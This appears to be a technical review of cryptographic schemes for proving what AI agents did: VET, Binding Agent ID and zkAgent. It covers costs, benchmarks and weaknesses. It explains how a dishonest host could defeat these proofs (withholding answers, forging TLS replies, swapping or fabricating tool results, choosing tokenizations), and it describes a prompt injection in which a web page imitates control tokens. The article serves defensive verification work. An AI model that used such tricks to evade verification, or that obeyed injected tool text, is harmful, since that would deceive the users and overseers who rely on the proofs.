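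Proving takes far longer than running the program. Lin and colleagues used the zkVM RISC Zero on an Apple M1 computer to compare two lists of 128 numbers and check the result against a threshold. The program ran in 9 milliseconds, and the proof took 15 seconds, about 1,700 times as long. Waiting 15 seconds may be acceptable for a small tool, but a ratio like this would make running a large language model in the zkVM impractical.

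### VET and the choice of a proof for each component

In VET (Verifiable Execution Traces), Grigor and colleagues combine these methods for agents that call a model company's API. They represent a run as a list of steps (y, T), where y is the model's text output and T is a set of triples (t, x, r), each containing a tool's name, input and result. In the share-price example, the first step contains one triple with the lookup tool, the ticker symbol and "57". The second step contains the text "The share costs 57 dollars" and no triples.

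Each tool result and model response in the trace needs its own proof. A tool proof shows that the tool returned r for x, and a model proof shows that the model API returned y and the tool calls for the transcript up to that point. The verifier also checks that the proofs fit together into one transcript, so the host, which runs the loop, cannot alter a result between one proof and the next.

The verifier has to know in advance which evidence to accept, or the host could set up its own notary and sign whatever it liked. Grigor and colleagues therefore define an Agent Identity Document, which lists the model and every tool with the proof method for each. For a component that uses web proofs, their name for notarized TLS sessions, the document specifies the server's address, the notary's public key, the protocol version, and hashes of two small programs. One program turns the agent's text into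 a web request, and the other extracts text from the reply. Without those hashes, the host could keep a genuine reply but extract the wrong number from it. A hash of the whole document serves as the agent's identity, so the host cannot replace the notary or the model entry without changing that identity.

The verifier can easily check the request if it sees all of it. If the host hides its instructions to the model, the verifier cannot tell from the visible text alone whether the host used the declared instructions. The document would then have to contain a commitment to the instructions, and the host would have to prove that the hidden part of the request matches it.

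Grigor and colleagues compared several methods by who can use them and how much overhead they add. TEEs suit models and tools on the host's own machines, with an overhead of 1 to 1.3 times the ordinary running time. Having a committee repeat the computation suits small deterministic programs. They put the overhead of cryptographic proofs at 100 to 10,000 times and considered them suitable only for small models, although zkLLM had already proved single passes of a 13-billion-parameter model. They chose web proofs based on TLSNotary's MPC-TLS for remote model APIs that receive passwords or private instructions, and a TEE proxy for public data.

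They measured the delay with 500-byte requests and 1 KB replies. The table gives the time per message in seconds, with the ratio to a direct call in brackets.

| Model | Direct call | TEE proxy | Web proof, 1st message | Web proof, 32nd message |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 2.18 | 2.29 | 3.30 (1.51×) | 7.30 (3.35×) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 | 1.97 | 2.46 (1.37×) | 6.61 (3.67×) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 | 4.68 | 5.34 (1.16×) | 8.86 (1.93×) |
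| Ministral 3B | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.33 (1.77×) | 5.94 (7.89×) |
| Ministral 8B | 0.90 | 1.06 | 1.59 (1.77×) | 6.03 (6.70×) |

Grigor and colleagues describe the overhead as typically below 3×. That holds early in a conversation, but by the 32nd message the overhead exceeds 3× for four of the five models. Each request to a model API contains the whole conversation so far, and the setup work for MPC-TLS grows with the amount of data. The later ratios may be somewhat too high, because they use the direct time for a single first message, and a direct call with a long history would take longer.

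Grigor and colleagues reduce the delay by having the host open a new TLSNotary session for each message and prepare it while the previous one is still running. A single session for the whole conversation took 9.8 seconds to set up for six messages, the most it could handle. Using separate sessions cut the initial setup to about 1.5 seconds and allowed 32 messages. The researchers also suggest summarizing older messages to keep requests short. A summary written by a model would need its own proof, since the host could otherwise alter the history in it.

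The test machines had network connections of about 5 gigabits per second and were within 10 milliseconds of the notary, which explains why the times are so much lower than TLSNotary's 14.5 seconds on home cable. These conditions are realistic for a company that runs agents in a data center, but not for an agent on a user's laptop.

### A trading agent and what its host can still do

Grigor and colleagues tested the framework with VeriTrade, an agent that trades cryptocurrency. It fetches prices from CoinGecko and market sentiment from the prediction market Polymarket through a TEE proxy. Claude Haiku 4.5 then decides on a trade through Anthropic's API, and a web proof covers the request and response. The agent carries out the trade on the exchange CoW Swap and submits the trace with the trade, so anyone can check that the decision matches the Agent Identity Document. A decision took 5.80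 seconds on average. Using a TEE proxy for the model call as well reduced this to 4.20 seconds, but that proxy would handle the API key and any private prompts in plaintext.

The guarantee depends on the model API and the data services behaving as specified and not colluding with the host. It would also fail if the notary colluded with the host or if someone stole the notary's signing key.

Even with honest services, the host can choose what to show. A host that wants VeriTrade to buy a certain coin can ask the model for a decision ten times, discard nine answers to hold, and publish the one answer to buy. The published trace is genuine, but the verifier never sees the other nine. The host can also delay a decision until the price has moved. Grigor and colleagues explicitly leave out withholding and delay, so VET authenticates a decision without showing that the agent acted independently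 of its host. They also acknowledge that VET does not stop the host from presenting an old proof again.

### Chaining turns in Binding Agent ID

*Binding Agent ID*, also from late 2025, checks each turn's proof inside the next turn's proof, whereas a VET verifier compares separate proofs. Lin and colleagues want to tie an agent's actions to a person and to fixed code, so they include a commitment to the agent's program in its identity. Someone who stole the agent's signing key could not run different code under the same identity.

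Before the first turn, one zkVM run checks that the operator's face matches a stored template, and another checks the agent's settings against a hash on the Ethereum blockchain. Each turn of the conversation is then a zkVM run with three tasks:

1. It runs the proof checker on the previous turn's proof and stops if the check fails.
2. It checks the web session with the model API or the tool. This includes the server's certificate, the derivation of the session keys, the tag on the reply, and a hash of the decrypted reply.
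3. It runs the agent's code on that reply, carries out any tool call, and outputs a hash of the new state of the conversation.

Each run also starts from the state in the previous proof, so the provider cannot skip or reorder turns or insert a different state, and the last proof covers every turn.

Lin and colleagues measured the prototype on the Apple M1 computer:

| Step | Program alone | Time to prove | Proof size | Time to verify |
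|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Operator's face | 9 ms | 15.00 s | 238 KB | 14 ms |
| Agent's settings | 13 ms | 31.35 s | 488 KB | 28 ms |
| Turn 1 | 17 ms | 40.14 s | 737 KB | 43 ms |
| Turn 2 | 19 ms | 37.68 s | 987 KB | 74 ms |
| Turn 3 | 15 ms | 38.29 s | 1,236 KB | 93 ms |

The five steps took about 162 seconds to prove, compared with 73 milliseconds for the programs alone. The time per turn stayed roughly level as the history grew, but each step added about 250 KB to the proof, although the paper's appendix claims a constant size of 150 to 250 KB. This growth suggests that the prototype kept the earlier proofs instead of compressing them. If it continued, a run of 100 turns would take more than an hour to prove and end with a proof of about 25 MB, which the user could still check in a few seconds.

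A more serious problem with the check of the web session is that the provider can forge the server's response. Lin and colleagues have the agent record its own TLS session and supply the session keys as private inputs. Without a notary or proxy, their protocol resembles the scheme that Zhang and colleagues rejected in 2019. A provider can complete a genuine handshake, encrypt "75" itself, and pass every check on the certificate, keys and tag. Lin and colleagues state that forging such a session would require breaking TLS. That is true for an outsider, but their threat model also includes an attacker who controls the machine where the agent runs and therefore has the keys.

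This flaw does not affect the chaining. The agent could get a notary to sign each web session, and the zkVM could check the signature before using the reply. The user would still have one final proof for the whole run, but would have to trust the notary again. Lin and colleagues do not report how much of the proving time the TLS check takes, so the effect of this change on proving time cannot be estimated from their measurements.

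### Which model wrote the reply

VET and Binding Agent ID both treat the model as a remote service. In VeriTrade, the web proof shows that Anthropic's server returned a particular text in reply to a particular request. The reply may name Claude Haiku 4.5, but the server supplies that name, so the proof doesn't establish which model ran. Binding Agent ID proves the execution of the agent's own code inside a zkVM, which takes the model's reply as outside input. Neither system commits to the model's weights or proves its computation.

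If the model company replaced the advertised model with a cheaper one, every check in either system would still pass. Grigor and colleagues accept this because they trust the model company. A user who doesn't trust the company needs a proof that the committed weights produced the text from the same transcript that contains the tool results. zkAgent, published in February 2026, combines such a proof with zkTLS and zkVM subproofs for the tools.

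## Proving a whole transcript in one pass: zkAgent, February to May 2026

zkAgent proves all of the model's steps in an agent run with one forward pass over the finished transcript. Its developers, Wang and colleagues of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, call this one-shot transcript proving. They posted their paper on the Cryptology ePrint Archive on 7 February 2026 and last revised it on 1 May. It is a preprint. Under an earlier title, Wang and colleagues list it as submitted to the USENIX Security conference and under review, so the benchmark results are the developers' own.

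According to the zkAgent abstract, one pass is enough because of the causal mask. The argument below is a reconstruction based on that explanation and on how transformers work.

### Why one pass is enough

The causal mask limits attention, the only operation that moves information between positions in the text, so that each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. Suppose attention simply averaged the values it received, and the first three positions held 2, 4 and 9. With the mask, their averages would be 2, 3 and 5. Adding a fourth token with the value 1 would give the fourth position (2 + 4 + 9 + 1)/4 = 4 and leave the first three results unchanged. Without the mask, every position would average over the whole text, so the new token would change the first three results from 5 to 4.

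Real attention uses a weighted average, but the weights also depend only on the positions it reads. The other operations in a transformer work on each position separately. So after the first layer, and after every later one, the values at a position depend only on the tokens up to that position. The final scores for the next token are therefore the same as if the text had stopped there.

The share-price run shows how a proof can use this. Suppose the transcript has nine tokens:

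| Position | Token | Written by | What the inference proof checks |
|---:|---|---|---|
| 1 | Price | User | No model choice |
| 2 | ACME | User | No model choice |
| 3 | lookup | Model | Matches the model's choice after position 2 |
| 4 | ACME | Model | Matches the model's choice after position 3 |
| 5 | end of call | Model | Matches the model's choice after position 4 |
| 6 | 57 | Tool | No model choice |
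| 7 | 57 | Model | Matches the model's choice after position 6 |
| 8 | dollars | Model | Matches the model's choice after position 7 |
| 9 | end of answer | Model | Matches the model's choice after position 8 |

The check on position 3 shows that the model would have written "lookup" after the question. The text before position 4 is therefore what the model would have read at its next step, so the check on position 4 can build on it, and so on to the end of the transcript. If the provider changed position 7 to "75", the check there would fail, because after position 6 the model scores "57" higher than "75".

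The model also computes scores for position 6, and it may have predicted a price of 60. The proof doesn't use these scores, since a tool's output doesn't have to match the model's prediction. The proof also has to fix which positions are observations. Otherwise the provider could label the "75" in the answer as an observation and avoid the check on it.

Proving each of the model's six tokens separately would take passes over 2, 3, 4, 6, 7 and 8 positions, or 30 positions in total. The single pass covers 8. Solberg (2026) counts positions the same way in *Sable*, a later system for proving larger models, with one pass over the prompt and every generated token except the last, which is never fed back into the model.

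Running a model on finished text instead of its own successive choices is called teacher forcing, and researchers had already used it to check outputs. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes two ways for a verifier with the weights to check an answer. The verifier can run the model again for every token, or run it once on the prompt and answer together and compare the model's choice at each position with the token in the answer. With zkAgent, a user without the weights can rely on the single-pass check, because the provider proves that the pass was computed correctly.

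The verifier in that work can also check randomly sampled tokens. It derives the random draw for each token from a hash of a seed and the token's position, so the draws are the same every time the model runs. Solberg's system derives the seed partly from a random number supplied by the client, which keeps the provider from choosing a convenient seed.

### From token numbers to the chosen token

According to Wang and colleagues, zkAgent's inference proof covers the transformer computation and also the steps before and after it:

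1. It proves the embedding lookup, which replaces each token's number in the vocabulary with a row of the model's embedding table.
2. It proves the positional encoding, which tells the model where each token stands.
3. It proves the transformer layers, including attention and normalization.
4. It proves decoding, which turns the final scores into a token.

zkGPT's proof starts from a matrix of embeddings, which the verifier can't compare directly with the text. Proving the embedding lookup as well solves this, because the proof then starts from token numbers that the verifier can check against the text. A lookup argument is a natural way to prove this step, with the committed embedding table as the list of permitted values.

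The proof has to cover positional encoding because attention by itself is mostly insensitive to word order. If a provider could assign positions freely, it might give the model "Apex fell below ACME" while the public transcript showed "ACME fell below Apex".

Decoding adds many comparisons. If the provider always takes the highest-scoring token, the proof must compare each choice with the rest of the vocabulary, which means over 25 million comparisons for a 512-token transcript written entirely by GPT-2. The rules must also break ties, or the provider could choose between the tied tokens. Solberg's rule takes the one with the lowest number. He also requires the answer to end with a stop token or at the agreed maximum length, because otherwise the beginning of any valid answer would pass as complete.

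The proof must also enforce the causal mask. Otherwise, the provider could plant "75" at position 7 and let position 6 attend to it, which might make the scores after position 6 favor "75". *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (2026) describes another transformer prover, which checks the mask separately. Solberg's system defines the attention weight of every later position as exactly zero.

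The text must be split into tokens before any of this. Solberg has the client do the splitting, so the client must see the whole text, including the provider's instructions. His verifier rejects a proof about text with a hidden beginning, because that text differs from the client's. Keeping the instructions secret would again require a commitment, as in VET.

### How a later token can change an earlier one

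One pass is equivalent to many only if the arithmetic is exact. Solberg points out that floating-point results depend on the program that computes them, the number of requests it processes together, and the order in which it adds numbers. A single pass could therefore give slightly different scores from the original run, which could change a close choice. An integer model avoids this problem because whole-number addition gives the same result in any order.

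Converting the model to integers can also let a later token change what the model computed at earlier positions. The conversion divides each value by a scale and rounds the result. Qu and colleagues explain that all values in a layer or tensor (a block of numbers the model processes together) typically share one scale. If the software sets that scale from the largest value in the whole input, a later token can change the scale used at earlier positions.

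Suppose the integers run from −127 to 127. After reading the tool result, the model gives "57" a score of 0.52 and "75" a score of 0.46. The largest value in the text so far is 1.27, so the software uses a step of 1.27/127 = 0.01. The scores become 52 and 46, and the model writes "57".

The next token, "dollars", produces a value of 12.7. In a pass over the longer text, the step is 12.7/127 = 0.1. The score of 0.52 is now 5.2 steps and 0.46 is 4.6 steps, so both round to 5 and the two tokens tie. If ties go to "75", the check on the model's "57" fails, although the provider did nothing wrong.

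A dishonest provider could use the same effect by trying different endings for the transcript until one shifted an earlier choice toward the token it wanted. The proof would be valid for the single pass, but the model would not have written that token in an ordinary run.

If the step is fixed in advance, for example from the largest values in a set of sample texts, later tokens can't change it. But an unusual text may then produce a value that doesn't fit. With a step of 0.01, the value 12.7 becomes 1,270, which is outside the permitted range, so the range check fails and the provider can't produce a proof. The rules could instead cap this at 127, but that turns 12.7 into 1.27 and may change the answer.

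Solberg scales the inputs to matrix products separately at each position, using the smallest power of two with which that position's values fit. Later tokens therefore don't affect the scale. The proof has to show that the provider chose each scale correctly. Some values can still go out of range elsewhere in the computation, and an honest provider then has to abandon the proof.

### Scales that come from the weights

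Wang and colleagues use what they call weight-dependent quantization. The quantization scales depend on the model's weights, not its input, so they stay the same within and across transcripts. The researchers also describe the scheme as unconditionally complete, meaning an honest provider can always finish the proof.

Both properties follow if the weights determine how large each value can become. One way to calculate these limits, again a reconstruction, starts with normalization. GPT-2 normalizes the list of numbers at each position so that their mean is 0 and their average square is 1, then applies learned weights. In a normalized list of four numbers, the squares add up to 4, so the list has length √4 = 2 as a vector, whatever the input text.

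The model then multiplies this list by a column of weights, say (0.3, 0.4, 0, 1.2). The length of the column is √(0.09 + 0.16 + 1.44) = 1.3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the dot product of two vectors is never larger in magnitude than the product of their lengths, so the result lies between −2.6 and 2.6 for every possible text. A step of 2.6/127, or about 0.02, always fits.

Similar limits apply to the rest of the model. Attention takes a weighted average, which can't exceed the largest value it reads. GPT-2's activation function never increases a number's absolute value. Where the model adds two values, the limit on the result is the sum of their limits. The provider can calculate the limits layer by layer, starting from the largest entries in the embedding and position tables, with a small allowance for rounding. It has to do this only once for each model, but it must also show that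 the scales match the committed weights, since users can't recalculate the scales without seeing the weights.

These limits make the integers less precise because they allow for values that hardly ever occur. GPT-2 uses lists of 768 numbers, so the limit for one product is √768, or about 28, times the length of the weight column. For a list unrelated to the column, the result is typically only about as large as the column's length. The worst-case limit therefore uses nearly 5 of 16 bits, leaving about 11 for a typical value. Adding limits over many layers uses more. A scale based on the weights solves the problem with later tokens, but only tests can show how closely the integer model follows the original.

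If a proof system sometimes fails on honest runs, a provider that substituted the model can claim that its run was one of those failures. Unconditional completeness rules out this excuse. Solberg writes that with open weights, a client can check the claim by running the integer model itself and seeing whether a value really went out of range. The client can't do this with closed weights, so unconditional completeness is more valuable there. Limits that hold for every input also prevent a tool from blocking the proof by returning text designed to push a value out of range.

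### The 512-token test on GPT-2

Wang and colleagues tested zkAgent on GPT-2 with a transcript of 512 tokens. They report that proving took 0.40 seconds per token, or about 205 seconds for the transcript, and that verification took 0.42 seconds. They also report that proving was 767 times faster than with zkGPT and verification was 10,384 times faster. zkGPT's verification took 4,361.09 seconds.

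These ratios imply a total proving time for zkGPT of about 157,000 seconds, or nearly 44 hours. If the comparison is based on one zkGPT proof for each of the 512 tokens, dividing the totals by 512 gives the time per proof. The last column shows the time Qu and colleagues measured for a single proof, which probably covered 32 tokens.

| | zkAgent, whole transcript | zkGPT, implied total | zkGPT, implied time per proof | zkGPT, time Qu and colleagues measured |
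|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Proving | 205 s | 157,000 s | 307 s | 21.8 s |
| Verification | 0.42 s | 4,361 s | 8.52 s | 0.35 s |

The implied proving time of 307 seconds is plausible. The 512 proofs would cover texts of 1 to 512 tokens, about 256 on average, or 8 times the length in Qu and colleagues' test. If proving time grew in proportion to length, the average proof would take about 175 seconds and the longest about 349.

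Most of the 767-fold speedup comes from replacing 512 proofs with one. If every proof took the same time regardless of length, this change alone would make proving 512 times faster. If the time were proportional to length, it would make proving 256.5 times faster, because the separate proofs would cover 1 + 2 + … + 512 = 131,328 positions, while the single pass covers 512. The remaining factor, about 1.5 in the first case and 3 in the second, could come from a faster prover. This factor may understate the prover's improvement, because zkAgent's proof also includes the embedding lookup and decoding.

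The comparison also favors zkAgent because it assumes that the model wrote every token. In a real agent run, many tokens are instructions and observations, which don't need separate proofs. If the model wrote only 100 of the 512 tokens, the provider would need 100 zkGPT proofs, which at 307 seconds each would take about 150 times as long as zkAgent's single pass. A per-token prover that reused its work on earlier positions would reduce the difference further.

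The verification figures are harder to explain. Replacing 512 checks with one accounts for a factor of 512, which leaves a factor of 20. The comparison implies 8.52 seconds per check, 24 times what Qu and colleagues measured. Longer texts don't fully explain this, since a check on 512 tokens would take only 5.6 seconds even if verification time grew in proportion to length. The rest may come from different hardware or settings. At the published 0.35 seconds per check, 512 checks would take 179 seconds, and zkAgent would be about 430 times faster. zkAgent's time of 0.42 seconds is more informative than either ratio, because it is short enough for a user to check every answer.

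zkAgent's 0.40 seconds per position is not especially fast. The zkLLM test on a model about the size of GPT-2 works out at 0.036 seconds per position for a text of 2,048 tokens. This suggests that proving one pass over a long text was already feasible in 2024, but it doesn't show that zkLLM is the better prover, because Sun and colleagues used a GPU and proved fewer steps. zkAgent added the proof that such a pass represents a whole run, including the token choices, and used scales under which the equivalence holds.

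With one-shot proving, the provider can't complete the pass until the run has ended, so a user would receive the answer and then wait almost three and a half minutes for the proof. With separate proofs, the provider could start during the run and divide the work among many machines. The time per token will also rise above 0.40 seconds for longer transcripts, because the number of position pairs in attention grows with the square of the length. Solberg found that attention made up about half of the work at 16,384 tokens in a much larger model.

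### Agents that rewrite their context

One-shot proving works only if the transcript is append-only, meaning that at every step the model read exactly the text before that step in the finished transcript. Many agents break this condition because a long run doesn't fit in the model's context window (the maximum amount of text it can read at once) or becomes too expensive to process.

Suppose a lookup returns a long web page that contains the price. The model writes the note "ACME: 57", and the software deletes the page to save space. The model then answers the user from the note. If the provider proves a pass over the full transcript, the page is still in the model's context when it generates the answer. The model might then output "57.00", as on the page, and the check on its original answer would fail. If the provider proves a pass over the shortened transcript, nothing before the note contains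 the price, so the check on the note would probably fail. The provider is honest in both cases but has no valid proof. Deleting text also shifts the remaining tokens, which changes their positional encodings.

A different mask that stops the answer from reading the deleted page would not solve this if the software runs the model again on the shortened text. The model first calculated the note's intermediate values while the page was still there. The second run calculates new values for the note, and the answer depends on those. The proof would have to include the note twice, once with each set of values.

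The more direct solution is to split the run wherever the software rewrites the context and prove each segment in one pass. If an agent summarizes its history twice, the provider would need three passes. The first covers the original text, the request for a summary, and the model's summary. The second begins with the instructions and that summary. The proofs must show that both segments contain the same summary, for example through a shared commitment. Lin and colleagues link the state of a conversation from one turn to the next in a similar way, but they need a new proof for every turn. Here the provider would need a new proof only after each rewrite, but would have to prove the instructions and summaries again.

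The proof also has to cover the rewriting itself. Otherwise, a provider could delete a notice that trading in ACME has been suspended and then correctly prove that the model recommended the share. If deletions follow a public rule, such as removing the oldest observation once the transcript reaches a certain length, the verifier can check them directly or rely on a zkVM proof. If the text is replaced with a summary, the proof of the first segment shows that the committed model wrote the summary, but not that it is complete or accurate.

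An agent may rewrite the transcript in ways that are easy to overlook, such as putting the current time at the top of its instructions before each step or dropping the model's reasoning from earlier turns. After either change, the final transcript no longer contains what the model read at earlier steps.

Even storing the transcript as ordinary text can cause a mismatch. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026), which uses teacher forcing to test language models on problems such as 28 × 43 = 1204, notes that several token sequences can represent the same number. A single pass considers only one of them, so it may count a correct answer as wrong. The researchers can then rerun the model step by step, but a provider with a failed proof cannot. If the model wrote "5" and "7" as separate tokens and the software later reads "57" as a single token, the software checks a token the model never generated.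 The provider therefore has to store the original token IDs as well as the text.

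## Joining tool results to the model's computation in zkAgent

In the share-price transcript, the one-pass inference proof covers every token the model wrote but not the "57" that came from the lookup tool. Wang and colleagues therefore require a zkTLS or zkVM subproof for each observation.

According to the zkAgent abstract, these subproofs bind each observation to an authenticated tool execution, and the result is a single end-to-end proof. The abstract doesn't list the conditions this binding enforces. The conditions below come from analyzing what a provider could otherwise change. They apply to any system of this kind and are not a description of zkAgent's own circuit.

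### What the combined proof has to show

A price lookup takes five steps from the model's call to the text the model reads next:

1. The model writes the tokens "lookup", "ACME" and "end of call".
2. A parser turns these tokens into a tool name, lookup, and an argument, ACME.
3. A template turns the argument into a web request for the price of ACME.
4. The server replies with a record that contains the current price, 57, and the previous day's price, 75.
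5. A conversion program extracts "57" and turns it into token numbers, which the software appends to the transcript.

The inference proof covers the first step, and the subproof shows that the server gave this reply to this request. The other three steps connect the two proofs. Let M be the tokens of the model's call, q the request, r the reply, and O the observation tokens. The combined proof must show that

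q = Request(Parse(M)) and O = Tokens(Extract(r)).

M and O must have the same values here as in the inference proof, and q and r must have the same values here as in the subproof. Everyone must also agree on the four programs (Parse, Request, Extract and Tokens) before the run.

If the transcript and the reply are public, the verifier can run these programs itself and compare the results. If they are private, the provider has to prove this text processing as well. The inference steps in the zkAgent abstract begin with the embedding lookup, which takes token numbers as input, so converting a tool's reply into tokens needs a separate check. A zkVM program could convert the reply and output a hash of the token numbers. The inference proof could then show that the model read tokens with the same hash.

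### Matching the request and the reply

Without the condition on q, the accepted transcript could show a call for ACME followed by the genuine price of Apex.

Comparing the call with the request is reliable only if no two different calls produce the same request text. Suppose a lookup takes a share symbol and an exchange code, and the software joins them. The symbol "ACM" on exchange "EX" and the symbol "ACME" on exchange "X" both become "ACMEX", so the provider could answer one call with the result of the other. Song avoids this for API requests with an encoding that records the type and length of every field and distinguishes an empty field from a missing one.

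The parser must also follow fixed rules. Models sometimes write malformed tool calls, and agent software often repairs them. If the model writes "lookup Acme shares" and the software is allowed to guess the stock symbol, the provider can choose the guess. A fixed parser either derives one symbol from that text or returns an error.

Without the condition on O, the provider could put any text in the observation, even if it had a genuine reply. If the condition required only that the observation appear somewhere in the reply, the provider could insert "75", the previous day's price, because the reply contains that too.

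Even when the text is correct, the provider might choose how to divide it into tokens. A ten-character result has nine places where it could be split, so there are up to 2⁹ = 512 divisions if the vocabulary contains all the pieces. They all look the same to a reader, but the model may respond differently to each. A provider that wanted the model to recommend ACME could try different divisions until it did. A fixed tokenizer permits only one division of a given text. In Song's design, the proof likewise checks how any token sequence supplied as private input arose from the text.

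### Where model text ends and tool text begins

The inference proof does not check observation tokens, so the provider must not be able to choose which tokens count as observations. The model's text should end only where the model generates an end-of-call or end-of-answer token. After a call, the converted reply determines how many observation tokens follow, and the model's next text starts immediately after them.

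Solberg notes that with FlashProve, Anthropic's prover for large models, a reply that the provider cuts short still passes as a shorter reply. In an agent run, such a cut could change a tool call. Suppose the model was going to write "ACME preferred", a different class of share from ACME's ordinary stock. If the provider could end the call after "ACME", the tool would return the price of the ordinary stock. The transcript would then contain a call the model never made, even though the model generated every token in it.

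The provider could also add an observation for which the model made no tool call. For example, it could fetch a genuine news report about ACME's worst quarter and place it before the answer. The zkTLS subproof would be valid, and the model would condition its answer on the report. To prevent this, the proof must match tool calls and observations one to one.

Chat models use control tokens to mark where the user's message or a tool result begins, and a tool result can contain text that imitates these tokens. Suppose a web page contains the characters that stand for the start of a user message, followed by an instruction to buy 100 shares. If the tokenizer turns those characters into the control token, the model treats the instruction as coming from the user. Both proofs are still valid, because the page did contain this text and the model did read it. Song's design tokenizes each segment separately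 and allows control tokens only in segments reserved for them. The page can still contain a request for the purchase in ordinary words, but the model receives it as part of a tool result.

Failed calls are harder to handle. If the price server doesn't answer, there is no reply to authenticate, and the software typically adds a message such as "lookup timed out". If the proof accepts such messages without evidence, the provider can suppress any price it dislikes, and the model may then use another source or answer from memory. But if the proof rejects them, an honest provider can't prove a run in which a server was down. One compromise is to list unproved errors in the public statement, so that the user can decide whether to rely on the answer. This problem doesn't arise when a program in a zkVM fails on bad input, because its error message can be proved like any other output.

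### Tying a result to one run and one call

The conditions on q and O still allow the provider to answer Tuesday's question with a zkTLS subproof from Monday, when ACME cost 75 dollars.

A similar substitution can happen within a run. An agent tracking ACME's share price might look it up at 10:00, when it is 57 dollars, and again at 11:00, when it is 60. If the provider swaps the replies, the price appears to fall. The two requests are identical, so checking each request against the model's call doesn't reveal the swap.

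The provider can rule out both by tying each web session to a hash of the transcript so far. Let N be the client's random number for this run, Q the question, M₁ and M₂ the two calls, and O₁ the first observation. During the first session, the notary signs the hash h₁ = H(N, Q, M₁) together with its record of the session, producing the signature s₁. The second session uses the hash h₂ = H(h₁, s₁, O₁, M₂).

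Monday's subproof fails because it contains a different random number. The swap fails because the provider can't calculate h₂ until it has the signature from the first session, so the second reply must come after the first. The signature is necessary because prices are easy to guess. Without it, the provider could guess at 10:00 that the price would reach 60, use that guess as O₁ to prepare the "second" session, and run the "first" session an hour later.

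These hashes don't stop the provider from opening twenty sessions for the same call and keeping the reply it likes best, since every reply would be genuine and recent. A notary could refuse to sign more than one session per hash, but it would have to remember the hashes it had signed. The user would also have to specify the notary in advance, or the provider could use a different notary for its second attempt.

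### Which subproof suits which tool

The tool determines which subproof is useful and what the user still has to trust:

| Tool | Subproof | What the user still trusts | Effect of repeating the call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator or code interpreter | zkVM | The committed program is correct | Same result |
| Search in a fixed set of documents | zkVM, with a commitment to the documents | Whoever chose the documents | Same result |
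| Share price or web search | zkTLS | The website and the notary | The result may change |
| Share order or payment | zkTLS | The broker or bank, and the notary | The agent may buy or pay twice |

Wang and colleagues are particularly concerned with tools that the provider hosts. These tools need zkVM subproofs because the provider controls the server. Even with these subproofs, the provider may still control the program's data. In a document search, for example, the provider could leave every unfavorable report about ACME out of the collection before committing to it.

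In a run that combines both types, everything the model writes after a zkTLS result depends on the notary and the website. Grigor and colleagues assume that the website behaves as specified.

Reusing an old zkVM subproof is harmless if the tool is a pure calculation, since 12 shares at 57 dollars are worth 684 dollars on any day. But if the tool uses random numbers, a provider that can choose the seed can retry until it gets the result it wants. If a simulation outputs "sell ACME" for one seed in twenty, the provider will get that result after about twenty attempts on average, and can then produce a valid proof of that run. To prevent this, the rules can require the provider to derive the seed from the hash of the transcript, which includes the client's random number.

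### Tools that keep state or act on the world

A coding assistant's tools work on files that change during the run. Suppose the assistant edits a function and then runs the tests. The provider could prove the edit on one copy of the project and run the tests on another copy where they pass. Each zkVM subproof would be valid, and the model would report that its edit worked.

Unlike the price lookup, this also requires each subproof to include a hash of the project files before and after the call. The files after one call must be the same as the files before the next. Lin and colleagues link the state of a conversation between turns the same way. For a coding tool, the hash has to cover everything that can affect the result, including installed libraries and settings.

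A zkVM can prove what a program wrote to its own simulated files, but not that an email reached its recipient or that a broker bought a share. For those actions, the provider can use zkTLS to prove that the service returned a confirmation. If the provider ties the TLS session to the transcript hash, the proof also shows that the order was placed after the model's tool call. Otherwise, the provider could buy shares first and then look for a run in which the model recommends buying them.

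The transcript proof covers only the orders in the transcript. A provider could send the same order twice and include only one confirmation in the transcript, or place an order that the model never requested. To detect this, the user needs evidence from the service. *Notarized Agents* (2026) describes Sello, a system for agents that run on infrastructure their owners don't control, in which the services an agent uses attest to what they observed. A user could compare a broker's full list of orders with the transcript and find any extra orders.

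Another difficulty is that zkAgent's inference proof covers the finished transcript, so the user can only check it after the agent has acted. If the check fails, the user can reject an answer, but a payment has already gone out. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) addresses the related question of whether the action a verifier authorized is the one that later takes place. It distinguishes between tying an authorization to a request and tying it to the execution.

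The service could instead check the agent before it acts. In Lin and colleagues' design, the other party can verify the agent's proof and a user-signed credential that limits what the agent may do and for how long. A broker could similarly require a proof of the transcript up to the order. This would prevent a fabricated order, but the broker would have to support the scheme, and the agent would have to wait for a proof before every purchase.

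### The coding-assistant test

Wang and colleagues report one test of the whole system, on what they call a real-world coding-assistant execution. End-to-end proving took 99.74 seconds and verification took 0.28 seconds. The abstract doesn't specify the model, transcript length, tools or hardware, or how the proving time was split between inference and the tool subproofs. The provider can start a tool's subproof during the run, so the 99.74 seconds could be either the sum of the times for all the steps or the elapsed time for steps that partly overlapped.

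At the GPT-2 rate of 0.40 seconds per token, 99.74 seconds would cover about 250 tokens, with no time left for the tools. A model with 7 billion parameters is about 56 times the size of the smallest GPT-2, so if proving time grew in proportion to size, that time would cover only four tokens. The test therefore probably used a small model and a short transcript, unless it ran on much faster hardware than the GPT-2 test. The verification time also suggests a small test, because it includes the tools but is still shorter than the 0.42 seconds for 512 tokens of GPT-2.

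Coding agents often read several files and run many commands, so their transcripts can be much longer than 250 tokens. Song ran a live agent session of 20 turns that grew to 18,506 tokens. At 0.40 seconds per token, proving that transcript would take more than two hours, even without the extra computation that attention needs for longer texts.

The tools in the test were probably small too, if a zkVM proved them. If proving a program takes 1,700 times as long as running it, 99.74 seconds would cover about 0.06 seconds of program time. That might be enough to read a file or make a simple edit, but a test suite that runs for 10 seconds would take almost five hours to prove. Faster hardware would shorten the proving time, but for a coding assistant that runs large test suites, proving the tools could take longer than proving a small language model.

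Wang and colleagues conclude from the test that verifiable agent execution is practical. A wait of 100 seconds is acceptable when someone checks an agent's work afterwards, and a check of 0.28 seconds is fast enough for any user. The two published times don't show whether this holds for the coding agents people use, because that depends mainly on the size of the model and the length of the transcript.

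## Objections and limits raised from March to August 2026

### Valid proofs of false answers

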